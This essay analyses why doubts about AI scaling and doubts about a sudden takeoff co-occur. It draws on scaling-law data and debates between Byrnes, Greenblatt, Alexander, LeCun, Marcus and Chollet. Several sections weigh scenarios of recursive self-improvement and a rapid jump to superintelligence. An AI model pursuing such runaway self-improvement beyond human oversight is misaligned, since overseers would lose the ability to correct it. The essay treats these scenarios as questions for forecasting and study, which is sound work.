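# Why Doubt About AI Scaling Often Comes With Doubt About a Sudden Takeoff: Separate Reasons or a Shared Stance?

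## What do scaling skeptics and takeoff skeptics each deny?

A scaling skeptic doubts that making today's kind of AI system larger and training it more will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all intellectual work. A takeoff skeptic doubts that AGI would far surpass human ability within days or months of being built. Many of the best-known critics of the AI industry hold both doubts. A person could hold either one alone, though, and it is not obvious why the two so often go together.

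The dispute is about language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes until the function predicts text well. Given the start of a sentence, it assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes two stages of training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict a vast body of text, and engineers track its error with a number called the loss. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave like assistants during this second stage.

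Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power, or compute. Researchers came to see it as a serious route to AGI because its results are unusually predictable. The loss approximately follows the curve L(C) = L₀ + a·C^(−b), where C is the compute, a and b are constants that researchers fit on small models, and L₀ is the minimum loss that remains however much compute is used. In *Will scaling work?* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cites OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which describes forecasting the finished model's performance from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute. The curve predicts only loss, and people disagree about whether a low enough loss amounts to general intelligence.

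Scaling skeptics and takeoff skeptics can both accept that AI is still progressing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Also at METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and probably the most famous critic of language models, grants that they do very well at programming and mathematics, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report of a talk in Seoul.

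### Two scaling claims

The claim that scaling will get us to AGI has a narrow and a wide version. The narrow claim is that more compute is enough, with methods staying roughly as they are. The wide claim is that today's kind of model is enough, provided researchers keep improving how they build and train it. People often switch between the two, and a lot of evidence bears on only one of them.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* plots capability as a curve against training compute. A better method shifts the curve to the left, so that the same capability takes less compute, or the same compute yields more capability. We can therefore write effective compute as A × C, where C is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run and A is an efficiency factor for the methods. The narrow claim is that raising C with A held fixed reaches AGI, and the wide claim is that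 raising A × C does.

A has risen fast. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the standard estimate, that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of capability fell about threefold each year between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to pretrain today could be matched with under 4 × 10^24 in three years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a much faster fall, of 16- to 60-fold each year from 2023 to 2025. The two estimates don't measure quite the same thing, because the second includes gains from the later stages of training and tracks the compute needed to match a level of capability that someone has already reached.

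Kaplan's post is the clearest sign so far that the distinction matters at the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new highs in capability. According to the fullest account of the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026, in Chinese), Kaplan holds that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capability over the past few years, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run.

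Some capability gains barely show up in pretraining loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had practically the same pretraining loss, 0.279, yet they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 had a clearly better pretraining loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a lower score on the index (137 against 149). In both cases, the difference in scores comes mostly from reinforcement learning.

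Someone who said in 2023 that adding compute would not be enough by itself can read Kaplan's figures as support. The figures don't support the claim that language models were the wrong kind of machine, because the models that improved were language models. This difference is the main reason to keep the two claims separate.

I would not lean on the word "dominated" too heavily, though.

Compute and method are hard to separate. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since laboratories use it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning as well as for the final run. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification that Anthropic's totals include reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the company's largest models to have used more.

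Many improvements in method yield large gains only at scale. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 91% of the efficiency gains up to 2025 to two changes whose benefit grows with compute. One was the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer that language models use today. The other was a better division of compute between model size and quantity of data. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a technique might save a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. In the notation above, A depends on C, so there is no unique way to divide the progress between them.

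"Method" also includes better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on each combination of model recipe and public dataset from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better recipes for a 3.7-fold gain. They suspect that data quality matters less in large models, and that the newer recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs workable.

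The wide claim is also vague, because nobody has fixed how much a model can change and still count as today's kind. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. A believer in scaling sees these as the same kind of model with better training, but a skeptic can reply that the new training supplied what earlier models lacked. From here on, "scaling skepticism" means doubt about the wide claim unless otherwise noted, and reasoning models count as language models.

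### Sudden, gradual or not at all

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A sudden takeoff lasts days to months, too fast for institutions to respond as they normally would. A gradual one takes years or decades and has large visible effects along the way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, did much to shape the idea of a sudden takeoff. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* quotes a 2008 passage in which Yudkowsky predicted a local jump in capability over weeks or hours. The mechanism usually proposed is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and the improved AI is better at making the next round of improvements.

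The speed of a takeoff, meaning how fast AI improves after AGI, is separate from when AGI arrives. Someone might expect AGI in 2070 and superhuman AI a week later, or AGI next year and then forty years of slow change. Newspaper coverage often treats both as a question of "how soon", which wrongly suggests that anyone who expects AGI to arrive late is a takeoff skeptic.

Takeoff skeptics deny different things. Some expect the transition from AGI to superintelligence to be slow. Others expect no such transition, either because they think AGI is not coming or because they reject the idea of a general intelligence that could keep increasing indefinitely. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor express both kinds of doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reject fast takeoff and expect transformative effects on the economy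 and society to take decades, and they also regard superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, as incoherent.

Doubt about a sudden takeoff can also mean doubt about fast gains in capability or doubt about fast change in the world. Yudkowsky's prediction was about capability, and one could accept it while still denying that the world would change quickly. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from the building of products and from their adoption, and they expect each to run at its own pace. In the subtitle of a post in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they deny that any threshold of capability will bring sudden impacts.

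Even "quick gains in capability" is ambiguous. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no scale for AI ability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. The same progress may look fast on one benchmark and slow on another. This matters less at the extremes, since a change within a week is sudden on any scale. But whether a change over a year or two counts as sudden can depend on what one chose to measure.

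People hold all four combinations of views on scaling and takeoff. Davidson reasons from the methods AI companies already use and takes seriously a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI without needing more hardware. In 2023, Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware together would reach AGI by 2040, and described a "slow takeoff" as already under way. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), expects a sudden takeoff, but from something other than language models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun considers language models a dead end. He has also long maintained that human-level AI will arrive gradually.

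| | Sudden takeoff | Gradual takeoff, or none |
|---|---|---|
| **Today's kind of model can reach AGI** | Davidson (as a live possibility) | Patel (as of 2023) |
| **Today's kind of model cannot reach AGI** | Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* | LeCun, as reported by Dina |

The examples in the top row fit less well than those in the bottom row. Davidson leaves open whether the explosion will happen, and Patel's phrase described progress in the preceding years, which is a weaker claim than a forecast of what follows AGI. The lower right-hand cell is the bundle this report tries to explain. A bundle is two or more beliefs that the same people tend to hold.

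### The camps, and four explanations

Three groups do most of the arguing. AI ethics researchers study the harms AI does now, such as bias, surveillance, poor labor conditions and the concentration of corporate power. Critics of deep learning argue on technical grounds that current neural networks lack something intelligence needs. LeCun partly fits this second group, since he is a pioneer of neural networks but thinks language models in particular lack an understanding of the physical world. AI-risk proponents such as Yudkowsky and Byrnes argue that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe.

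Members of the first two groups often define themselves against two narratives. The hype narrative is that AI will soon be immensely powerful and beneficial, and the doom narrative is that AI will soon be powerful enough to destroy or disempower humanity. Both narratives depend on AI soon becoming very powerful, so a critic who doubts that disagrees with both. LeCun told Fortune he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, deluded (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

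Why, then, do the two doubts keep company? There are four candidate explanations, and more than one may be true of the same person.

- **Separate grounds.** A critic has one set of reasons for doubting scaling and another for doubting a sudden takeoff, and finds both convincing. If so, a change of mind about language models should leave the other doubt standing.
- **Shared premise.** Both doubts follow from one deeper belief, for instance that intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine can simply have more of. A critic who gave up that belief should then waver on both.
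- **Alliance.** The doubts go together because a critic's allies share them, or because they are useful to those allies against rivals, a pattern that researchers have modeled for political beliefs. Here the doubts should follow friendships and enmities more closely than they follow technical evidence.
- **Selection.** Nobody's reasoning links the doubts, but groups and audiences filter people. A researcher who thinks language models are a dead end and also fears a sudden takeoff makes an awkward guest on a panel against AI hype, and may stop getting invitations. The bundle would then look much stronger among famous critics than among AI researchers at large.

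## Does doubt about scaling give a reason to doubt a sudden takeoff?

Doubt about scaling gives a reason to doubt a sudden takeoff to someone who thinks language models would bring a more sudden takeoff than whatever might replace them. Someone who expects the opposite should find a sudden takeoff more likely as the prospects of language models get worse.

Write L for the claim that scaling language models reaches AGI, and S for the claim that a sudden takeoff happens at some point. P(S|L) is the probability of a sudden takeoff if L is true, and P(S|not L) is its probability if L is false. The overall probability is an average of the two, weighted by how likely L is:

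P(S) = P(S|L) × P(L) + P(S|not L) × (1 − P(L))

Suppose three people start with different views about takeoff, then each loses faith in language models and lowers P(L) from 0.8 to 0.2. These numbers are invented.

| What the person expects | P(S) if L | P(S) if not L | P(S) before, at P(L) = 0.8 | P(S) after, at P(L) = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models are the fast route | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
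| Their replacement is the fast route | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Neither route is fast | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The change in P(S) equals the change in P(L) multiplied by the gap P(S|L) − P(S|not L). In the top row, that is −0.6 × 0.4 = −0.24. So the same loss of confidence in scaling lowers the probability of a sudden takeoff if the gap is positive, raises it if the gap is negative, and leaves it unchanged if the gap is zero.

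This arithmetic keeps the two conditional probabilities fixed while P(L) changes, but real evidence may change all three. For instance, if language models stalled because experiments had become too expensive, that would be a reason to expect slow progress from other methods too.

The formula also shows that a confirmed scaling skeptic can learn little about takeoff from language models. At P(L) = 0.2, P(S|not L) already gets four-fifths of the weight, and at P(L) = 0 it gets all of it. To judge how likely a sudden takeoff is, the skeptic needs a view about what would come instead of language models.

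### If language models are what would automate AI research

Recursive self-improvement, the usual mechanism for a sudden takeoff, is a feedback loop that needs AI capable of doing AI research. If language models are the only systems likely to take over that research, and they turn out to be incapable of it, the loop never starts and people go on improving AI at human speed. Anyone who holds this view belongs in the top row of the table and can cite doubt about scaling as a reason to doubt a sudden takeoff.

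However, a system that falls short of AGI might still automate AI research. It might never be able to run a company, yet still write the code and run the experiments that lead to its successor. *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026), a post on LessWrong, rejects the idea that transformers will reach transformative AI, meaning AI that radically changes the world. But it forecasts such AI in 2 to 10 years, with more weight on the short end because transformers will speed up the search for a better design. On this view, L is false but much of the feedback loop remains.

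Byrnes thinks language models will always be worse than people at inventing a new kind of AI. He compares their likely contribution to that of PyTorch, a software library that researchers use to build neural networks. If he is right, language models won't start a loop in which AI keeps building better AI. He still expects a sudden takeoff, because he thinks one can happen without that loop.

### Byrnes's case for a sudden takeoff without language models

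Byrnes's argument in *Foom & Doom 1* runs roughly as follows.

1. The human brain proves that some learning algorithm can invent sciences and build companies with no outside help. The algorithm can't be enormously complicated, because people have only about 25,000 genes, and those genes also have to specify the rest of the body.
2. Language models don't have this algorithm. They get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which takes them quickly to what people already know and leaves no clear way to go much further.
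3. The missing algorithm would need very little compute. Byrnes guesses that something like one gaming graphics card could train it from scratch to human level, using a thousandth of the compute that went into GPT-4. By the time anyone finds it, the world will have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies.
4. Very little work separates a version that impresses people from one that far surpasses them. A system that can't copy human understanding has to build its own, and anything that would stop it from passing human level would probably have stopped it from getting there. Byrnes puts the remaining work at 0 to 30 person-years. The corresponding figure in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models automate AI research, is millions of person-years.
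5. Developers can then make the system larger, run it faster and copy it. Byrnes expects the whole passage, from a method that looks irrelevant to superintelligence, to take between zero and two years, and thinks a single training run might cover it.

The two-year figure is more compatible with a sudden takeoff than it looks. Byrnes counts from when the method still seems unimportant, well before human level, so progress from human level upward would take less than two years.

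Byrnes explains how his view differs from the usual story using Nick Bostrom's formula, in which the rate of improvement equals optimization power (the effort going into making AI better) divided by recalcitrance (how hard AI is to improve). People who expect a sudden takeoff from language models think recalcitrance is high and rising, but that automated research will make the effort grow even faster. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low once researchers have the right algorithm, so ordinary human effort would be enough for a sudden takeoff. AI that improves itself would only shorten an already short takeoff.

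Steps 1 to 3, if correct, establish only that AGI could be cheap. Nearly all of the suddenness comes from step 4.

One objection is that, with so much money to be made, someone would already have found a much better method if one existed. Byrnes concedes that lucrative technologies rarely make a sudden leap that they could have made many years earlier, though he offers some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. His main reply is that the brain uses at least one powerful learning algorithm that researchers haven't discovered despite decades of work and billions of dollars.

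He also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. He argued that a problem can resist people for a long time and still have a short, elegant answer. The example is weaker now that the first proof has turned out to be long. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and the language model Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, with 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the length at 60,000 pages. Alpöge suspects that most of the proof is unnecessary, though, and a long first proof doesn't rule out a short one. The result counts more strongly against Byrnes's comparison of language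 models with a software library. But that comparison could still hold for inventing new kinds of AI, because such ideas can't be checked line by line as a proof can.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote the most detailed reply to Byrnes in the comments. He expects takeoff to last between six months and a few years, with some chance of a decade. He thinks language models will probably automate AI research (about 65% likely if AGI arrives before 2035), but says his view of takeoff doesn't depend much on that. His reasons would also apply to a new paradigm. A new method usually works badly before it works well, and developers can combine the early version with the language models they already have. The method would also become viable first on an enormous cluster of chips. Greenblatt expects someone to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, using far more hardware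 than a gaming card, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on such a card.

Greenblatt also disputes Byrnes's favorite precedent, AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned Go by playing against itself. Byrnes takes it to show that once a program is skilled at all, it can easily become superhuman. Greenblatt measures this improvement in standard deviations, which describe how widely human players differ in skill. He puts a skilled player about 2 above the median and a strongly superhuman program about 7.5 above it. Go programs gained perhaps 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute, so going from skilled to superhuman took something like 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI in general, he expects only about 1.2 per tenfold increase near the top of the human range. At that rate, the same improvement of 5.5 standard deviations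 would take nearly 40,000 times the compute. Greenblatt equates two years of AI progress with roughly a 400-fold gain in effective compute, so the improvement would take about three and a half years if AI did nothing to speed up the research.

Byrnes answers that nobody will pay attention to the clumsy early versions, because a new method won't look impressive until it does something language models can't, and by then it will be nearly finished. This is a good reason to expect the change to surprise people, but a weaker reason to expect the last stretch of work to be short. Another commenter pressed him on why a method should need a great deal of work before it impresses anyone and hardly any afterward. Byrnes replies that the core algorithm is simple. But the core of a language model is simple too, as Greenblatt points out. One could explain it in about 30 pages, and getting from there to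 current models still took years.

I think Greenblatt has the stronger case, mostly because step 4 rests on little besides a disputed analogy. He still gives about 3% to an extreme version of Byrnes's scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 top-end chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. He gives 10% to a jump worth at least two years of progress happening before AI can fully automate AI research.

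### If the bottleneck is somewhere else

In the bottom row of the table, the kind of AI makes no difference. Clinical trials take years, chip factories take years to build, and companies are slow to reorganize their work around a new tool. Narayanan and Kapoor make this kind of argument when they say AI will spread slowly through the economy. Someone persuaded by it should doubt a sudden takeoff equally whether language models succeed or fail.

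This reasoning applies much better to AI's effects on the world than to gains in its capability. Delays in hospitals don't stop a laboratory from training a better model. A bottleneck can rule out a sudden rise in capability only if it lies within AI development, such as the supply of chips or the time experiments take. Byrnes's hypothetical algorithm, which a few chips could train in a couple of weeks, would avoid most of these limits.

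People also disagree about what slow adoption is evidence of. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel calls blaming slow diffusion "cope" for capabilities that the models lack. He quotes Byrnes, who asks how skilled and experienced newcomers manage to find a place in an economy. If Patel is right, companies have been slow to use language models because of what the models can't do. That would support scaling skepticism, but it would be little evidence of how companies would treat an AI that could learn a job as a person does. So a critic can't safely cite slow adoption as evidence both that language models are deficient and that any AI would spread slowly.

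### Would a new paradigm take a long time?

Many scaling skeptics say that if AGI needs a new paradigm, it must be a long way off. Byrnes objected to this reasoning in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), arguing that 10 or 20 years is plenty of time for techniques that barely exist today to appear and mature. Scott Alexander added numbers to this argument in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in May 2026.

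Alexander asks how new the paradigm would have to be. LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus both think the field went wrong with transformers, but LeCun still expects the first AGI to use deep learning, and Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. So AGI may need an advance as large as the transformer, which arrived in 2017, or at most one as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010. He estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they have already lasted. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for an equally large advance is nine years, and the median wait for one as large as deep learning is sixteen. He gives the advance a 25% chance of arriving within three years in the first case and within five in the second.

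The figures follow from a formula. If something has lasted p years, the probability that it will last at least f more years is p/(p + f). Setting this to one half gives the median, f = p. Setting it to three quarters gives f = p/3, which is three years for the transformer and a little over five for deep learning. Alexander mentions that the wait could also be much longer, but doesn't give numbers. Setting the probability to one quarter gives f = 3p, so a person who uses this formula to reach a 25% chance of a new transformer within three years must also accept a 25% chance of waiting more than 27.

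In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander defends the rule as the default under "true ignorance", using the example of a geyser. If a sign says the geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption within the next hour would be an extraordinary coincidence. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

The physicist Carlton Caves examined the same formula, which the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made popular, in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). Caves grants that if you come across something at a random moment in its life and don't know its age, there is an even chance that it is in the first half. But once you know its age, the forecast depends on how long things of that kind usually last. Gott's formula leaves this out, so it gives a 90-year-old, for example, an even chance of reaching 180. If Π(t) is the probability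 that such a thing survives to age t, the chance that one of age p lasts another f years is Π(p + f)/Π(p). That agrees with Gott's formula at every age only if Π(t) is proportional to 1/t, which means that there is no typical lifetime. Caves concludes that people should use the formula only where they can identify no relevant time scale.

He gives an example from baseball. In 1996 Gott applied the rule to the Chicago White Sox, who had last won the World Series in 1917. The rule implied a 10% chance that they would win another by 2005, while giving every team an equal chance each year would have implied 26%. They won in 2005. Knowing the number of teams was more useful than knowing how long it had been since the last title.

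AI research has time scales too. Alexander mentions that the number of researchers has grown very fast and that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. He uses this growth to argue that Lindy's Law probably overstates the wait. That may be right, but it means he isn't in the state of ignorance that the law requires.

A cruder method is to count past large advances and assume that they arrive at random at a steady rate, so that the time since the last one doesn't matter. Alexander's list has two in the 16 years since 2010, deep learning and the transformer. At that rate, the chance of another within three years is 1 − e^(−3/8), or about 31%. Counting from 1967, his date for the multi-layer perceptron, gives two in 59 years and a chance of about 10%. The field has grown, which supports the higher figure, but starting the count in the year of a breakthrough inflates it. Alexander's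 25% is within this range, so his estimate is reasonable even though his argument for it is poor. But the estimate is for an advance as large as the transformer, and such an advance might not be the one that AGI needs.

None of this settles how fast a takeoff would be. Alexander notes that laboratories have already built up their computing power, so they could quickly train a new kind of model at the scale of a human brain. Byrnes expects a sudden takeoff for a similar reason. But Alexander also expects a new paradigm to start wherever language models stop and to continue "at the same rate", which would make the transition smooth. Byrnes expects the new paradigm in 5 to 25 years, so he thinks the wait could be long but the takeoff would still be sudden.

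### Where the link needs an extra premise

One link between the doubts is logical, since there can be no takeoff of any kind if nobody ever builds AGI. It therefore helps to split P(S|not L) into two factors, the probability that AGI arrives by some other route and the probability that the takeoff is sudden if it does. The 0.1 in the top row of the table could be 0.5 × 0.2, for someone who thinks AGI is fairly likely to arrive by another route and that the takeoff would probably be gradual. It could also be 0.1 × 1, for someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely to arrive but that the takeoff would certainly be sudden if it did. Both people doubt a sudden takeoff, but they disagree about how likely AGI is to arrive by another route and how likely a sudden takeoff would then be.

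By Bayes' rule, doubt about a sudden takeoff can also affect confidence in scaling. Suppose the person in the top row, who starts with P(L) = 0.8, becomes certain that no sudden takeoff is coming. Their P(L) should fall to 0.4/0.58, or about 0.69. With the same certainty, the person in the middle row should become more confident in language models, going from 0.80 to 0.89. So doubt about takeoff doesn't give much support to doubt about scaling, even with conditional probabilities this far apart.

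If someone expects AGI by another route, their doubt about scaling gives them a reason to doubt a sudden takeoff only if they also hold some premise about that route. The premise could be Greenblatt's claim that new methods start out clumsy and need a lot of computing power, or that some bottleneck affects every kind of AI. Whether a skeptic already has such a premise depends partly on why they doubt language models. Byrnes distinguishes people who think the world will run out of data or computing power before language models reach AGI from people who think language models are built wrong. Scarce computing power would probably slow other kinds of AI too, so it gives some reason to expect a gradual takeoff. Byrnes starts from the belief that language models lack a crucial ingredient, which gives no such reason.

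## What reasons do prominent critics give for each doubt?

Among the best-known skeptics, only François Chollet and the pair Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have detailed arguments against a sudden takeoff. Both arguments would hold even if language models turned out to be a route to AGI. Yann LeCun expects human-level AI to arrive gradually but has said little about why. Gary Marcus and the linguist Emily Bender object to language models for reasons unrelated to the speed of a takeoff.

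### What language models lack

In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, written in 2022 during a public argument with Scott Alexander, Marcus gave a 90% chance that AI needs a paradigm shift (Alexander gave 60%) and an 80% chance that the answer will include symbol manipulation (Alexander gave 34%). Symbol manipulation means storing explicit facts and rules and applying them by logic, as a database does. Marcus gave a less than 20% chance of reaching AGI and reliable reasoning just by scaling the existing kinds of neural network.

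Marcus argued that scaling had already had a bigger budget than all but a handful of projects in history, and the models still made elementary mistakes. His best evidence was BIG-bench, a large collection of tests with 442 authors. The BIG-bench paper reported that many abilities improved with scale while others hardly moved, and concluded that those others would need new approaches. Marcus thought the models needed a long-term memory that they could search and update, and explicit models of a changing world. He called all this evidence, and objected when Alexander described it as a claim of proof.

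Marcus also said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a GPT-10 that was simply a bigger GPT-3 could take in whole novels and films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives. Nobody has built such a model, because developers got more out of reinforcement learning and better data than out of size alone. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is probably the closest, and it scored lower than o3 on an index of general capability despite having a better pretraining loss. So far, Marcus has been right on the narrow claim that more compute alone is not enough.

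Marcus's wider claim has held up less well. He doubted that existing kinds of neural networks could reason reliably, and Claude has since helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus could reply that a proof checker is itself a program that manipulates symbols. He foresaw a dispute like this in 2022, when he wrote that if the first AGI were half language model and half symbolic system, the fans of language models would declare victory and he could fairly claim a moral one. But a checker only accepts or rejects a proof, and a mathematician working with a language model found this one.

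Marcus doesn't seem to have given up his main point. In May 2026, Alexander still described him as expecting AGI to combine deep learning with something else.

Marcus's case against scaling contains no argument about takeoff speed. The closest he comes is an offer to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that there would be no AGI by 2029, which concerns when AGI arrives. Since he thinks scaling will probably fail, his view of takeoff should depend mainly on what he expects from some other system. His candidate is the hybrid of networks and symbols, but he doesn't say how quickly a hybrid would improve once it reached human level.

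LeCun is more specific. In a talk that Brown University (2026) reported in April, he called it "complete BS" that language models will reach human-level intelligence, and said they lack a world model. A world model predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an action. To plan, a system uses this model to predict, step by step, the results of many possible sequences of actions, then picks the sequence whose predicted result best serves its goal. Language models learn to predict words instead. LeCun thinks systems will have to learn world models from video, sound and other noisy data, which the developers of language models tend to ignore. His new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion, so he now has a commercial stake in being right.

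Yann LeCun doesn't think language models are useless. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* records his complaint that people had misreported him, when he had called them a dead end only as a route to human-level AI. In the interview excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he limited the claim to the type of language model in use at the time, which he said could not acquire common sense about physical reality.

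In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that he could not imagine building agentic systems, meaning AI that carries out tasks by itself, unless those systems could predict the consequences of their actions. Yet people have built many agents from language models, and these agents do real work. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cites Anthropic's statement in May that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. Either agents can work without a world model, or language models have learned enough of one for software work.

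Software is an easy case, though, because an agent that writes a bad line of code can run it, read the error and try again, with little need to predict the result. A household robot that drops a pan of boiling water can't undo the spill. LeCun already grants that language models are very good at programming and mathematics, and his claim about world models remains plausible for work in which mistakes do serious harm and are hard to undo. But even if he is right about that work, the systems he calls a dead end could still do a large part of intellectual work, including much of AI research.

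There is little on record about why critics doubt a sudden takeoff. According to Sandbox Labs AI's *Human-Level AI* (2024), a blog post about LeCun's views, he expected the remaining steps to take years or decades and didn't think machines would become superintelligent on one particular day. The post doesn't give a reason. His list of what AI still lacks, which in a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* included world models, lasting memory and the ability to plan at several levels, suggests a possible one. If researchers have to invent these one at a time, progress should come in stages.

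This supports a long wait much better than it supports a slow takeoff. Suppose a system scores 0.9 for its world model, 0.9 for memory and 0.05 for planning (the numbers are invented). If its ability is the average of the three scores, raising the planning score to 0.9 increases its ability from 0.62 to 0.9, a moderate step. If the scores multiply, because no part is much use without the others, the same change increases its ability from 0.04 to 0.73. LeCun's stages would be gradual only in the first case, but his account of planning, in which a planner is useless without a world model, seems closer to the second. Byrnes agrees with him that language models lack something crucial, but expects a sudden takeoff, partly because he thinks the last missing piece will matter so much.

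LeCun could give a better reason for doubting a sudden takeoff. In the same talk he rejected the term AGI because, he said, human intelligence is quite specialized, and he said that Meta, his employer at the time, preferred "advanced machine intelligence". If human ability is a collection of specialized skills, machines could overtake people in one skill after another over many years, with no single moment when everything changes. That would be true even if the machines were language models. But LeCun made the point to explain a name, and it would take further argument to conclude from it that takeoff would be slow.

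We can't learn much from the order in which LeCun came to these views. In April 2017, before there were any large language models, he said that AGI was still far off and superhuman AI farther, which is a view about when AGI will arrive (Castellanos, 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*). By May 2022 he was saying that scale alone would probably not be enough, in posts that Marcus quoted with approval. His remarks about gradual arrival date from 2024.

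### Is there a general intelligence that could explode?

Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, doubted a sudden takeoff before he doubted scaling. His own list of essays dates *The Singularity Is Not Coming* to August 2012. He sums it up by saying that science has advanced at a linear pace despite exponentially growing resources. *The Limitations of Deep Learning* followed in July 2017, and his main essay on takeoff, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, in November 2017. All three essays came before the first large language models, so he can't have inferred his view of takeoff from their failings.

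Yudkowsky quoted much of Chollet's November essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017). As quoted there, Chollet's argument has four parts.

1. There is no such thing as general intelligence. A mathematical result, the "no free lunch" theorem, shows that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems, and every intelligent system we know of is specialized. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long.
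2. Intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture, so nobody can increase it indefinitely by improving the brain alone. If brains were what mattered, people with extraordinary IQs would have extraordinary power, and they don't.
3. No individual human can design an AI smarter than a human. Civilization does that, over a long time, and AI systems will join the effort as contributors.
4. Self-improving systems are common already. Robots help to build better robots, and money makes more money. Such systems run into bottlenecks and provoke reactions against them, so in practice they improve along a straight line or an S-shaped curve.

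The first part is the weakest. Yudkowsky shows why with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting tosses of a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the probability of heads on the next toss at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151/227, or about two-thirds. The theorem is that no rule does better than guessing if every possible sequence of tosses is equally likely. But in a world with some biased coins, Laplace's rule adapts to each coin's bias, while a rule that always predicts 73% heads works well for only one kind of coin. So one method can be more general than another in any world with patterns, including ours. Yudkowsky also gives the example that humans, unlike octopuses, solve problems on the Moon.

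He answers the second and third parts mainly with AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that started from nothing and surpassed everything people knew about Go after three days of playing against itself. No human genius could have done that, so we can't use the range of human ability to judge how capable a machine could become. This is a good answer to the claim that a single system can never outdo a civilization. But Go is a closed game with perfect feedback, so the example doesn't show that a machine could do the same in science.

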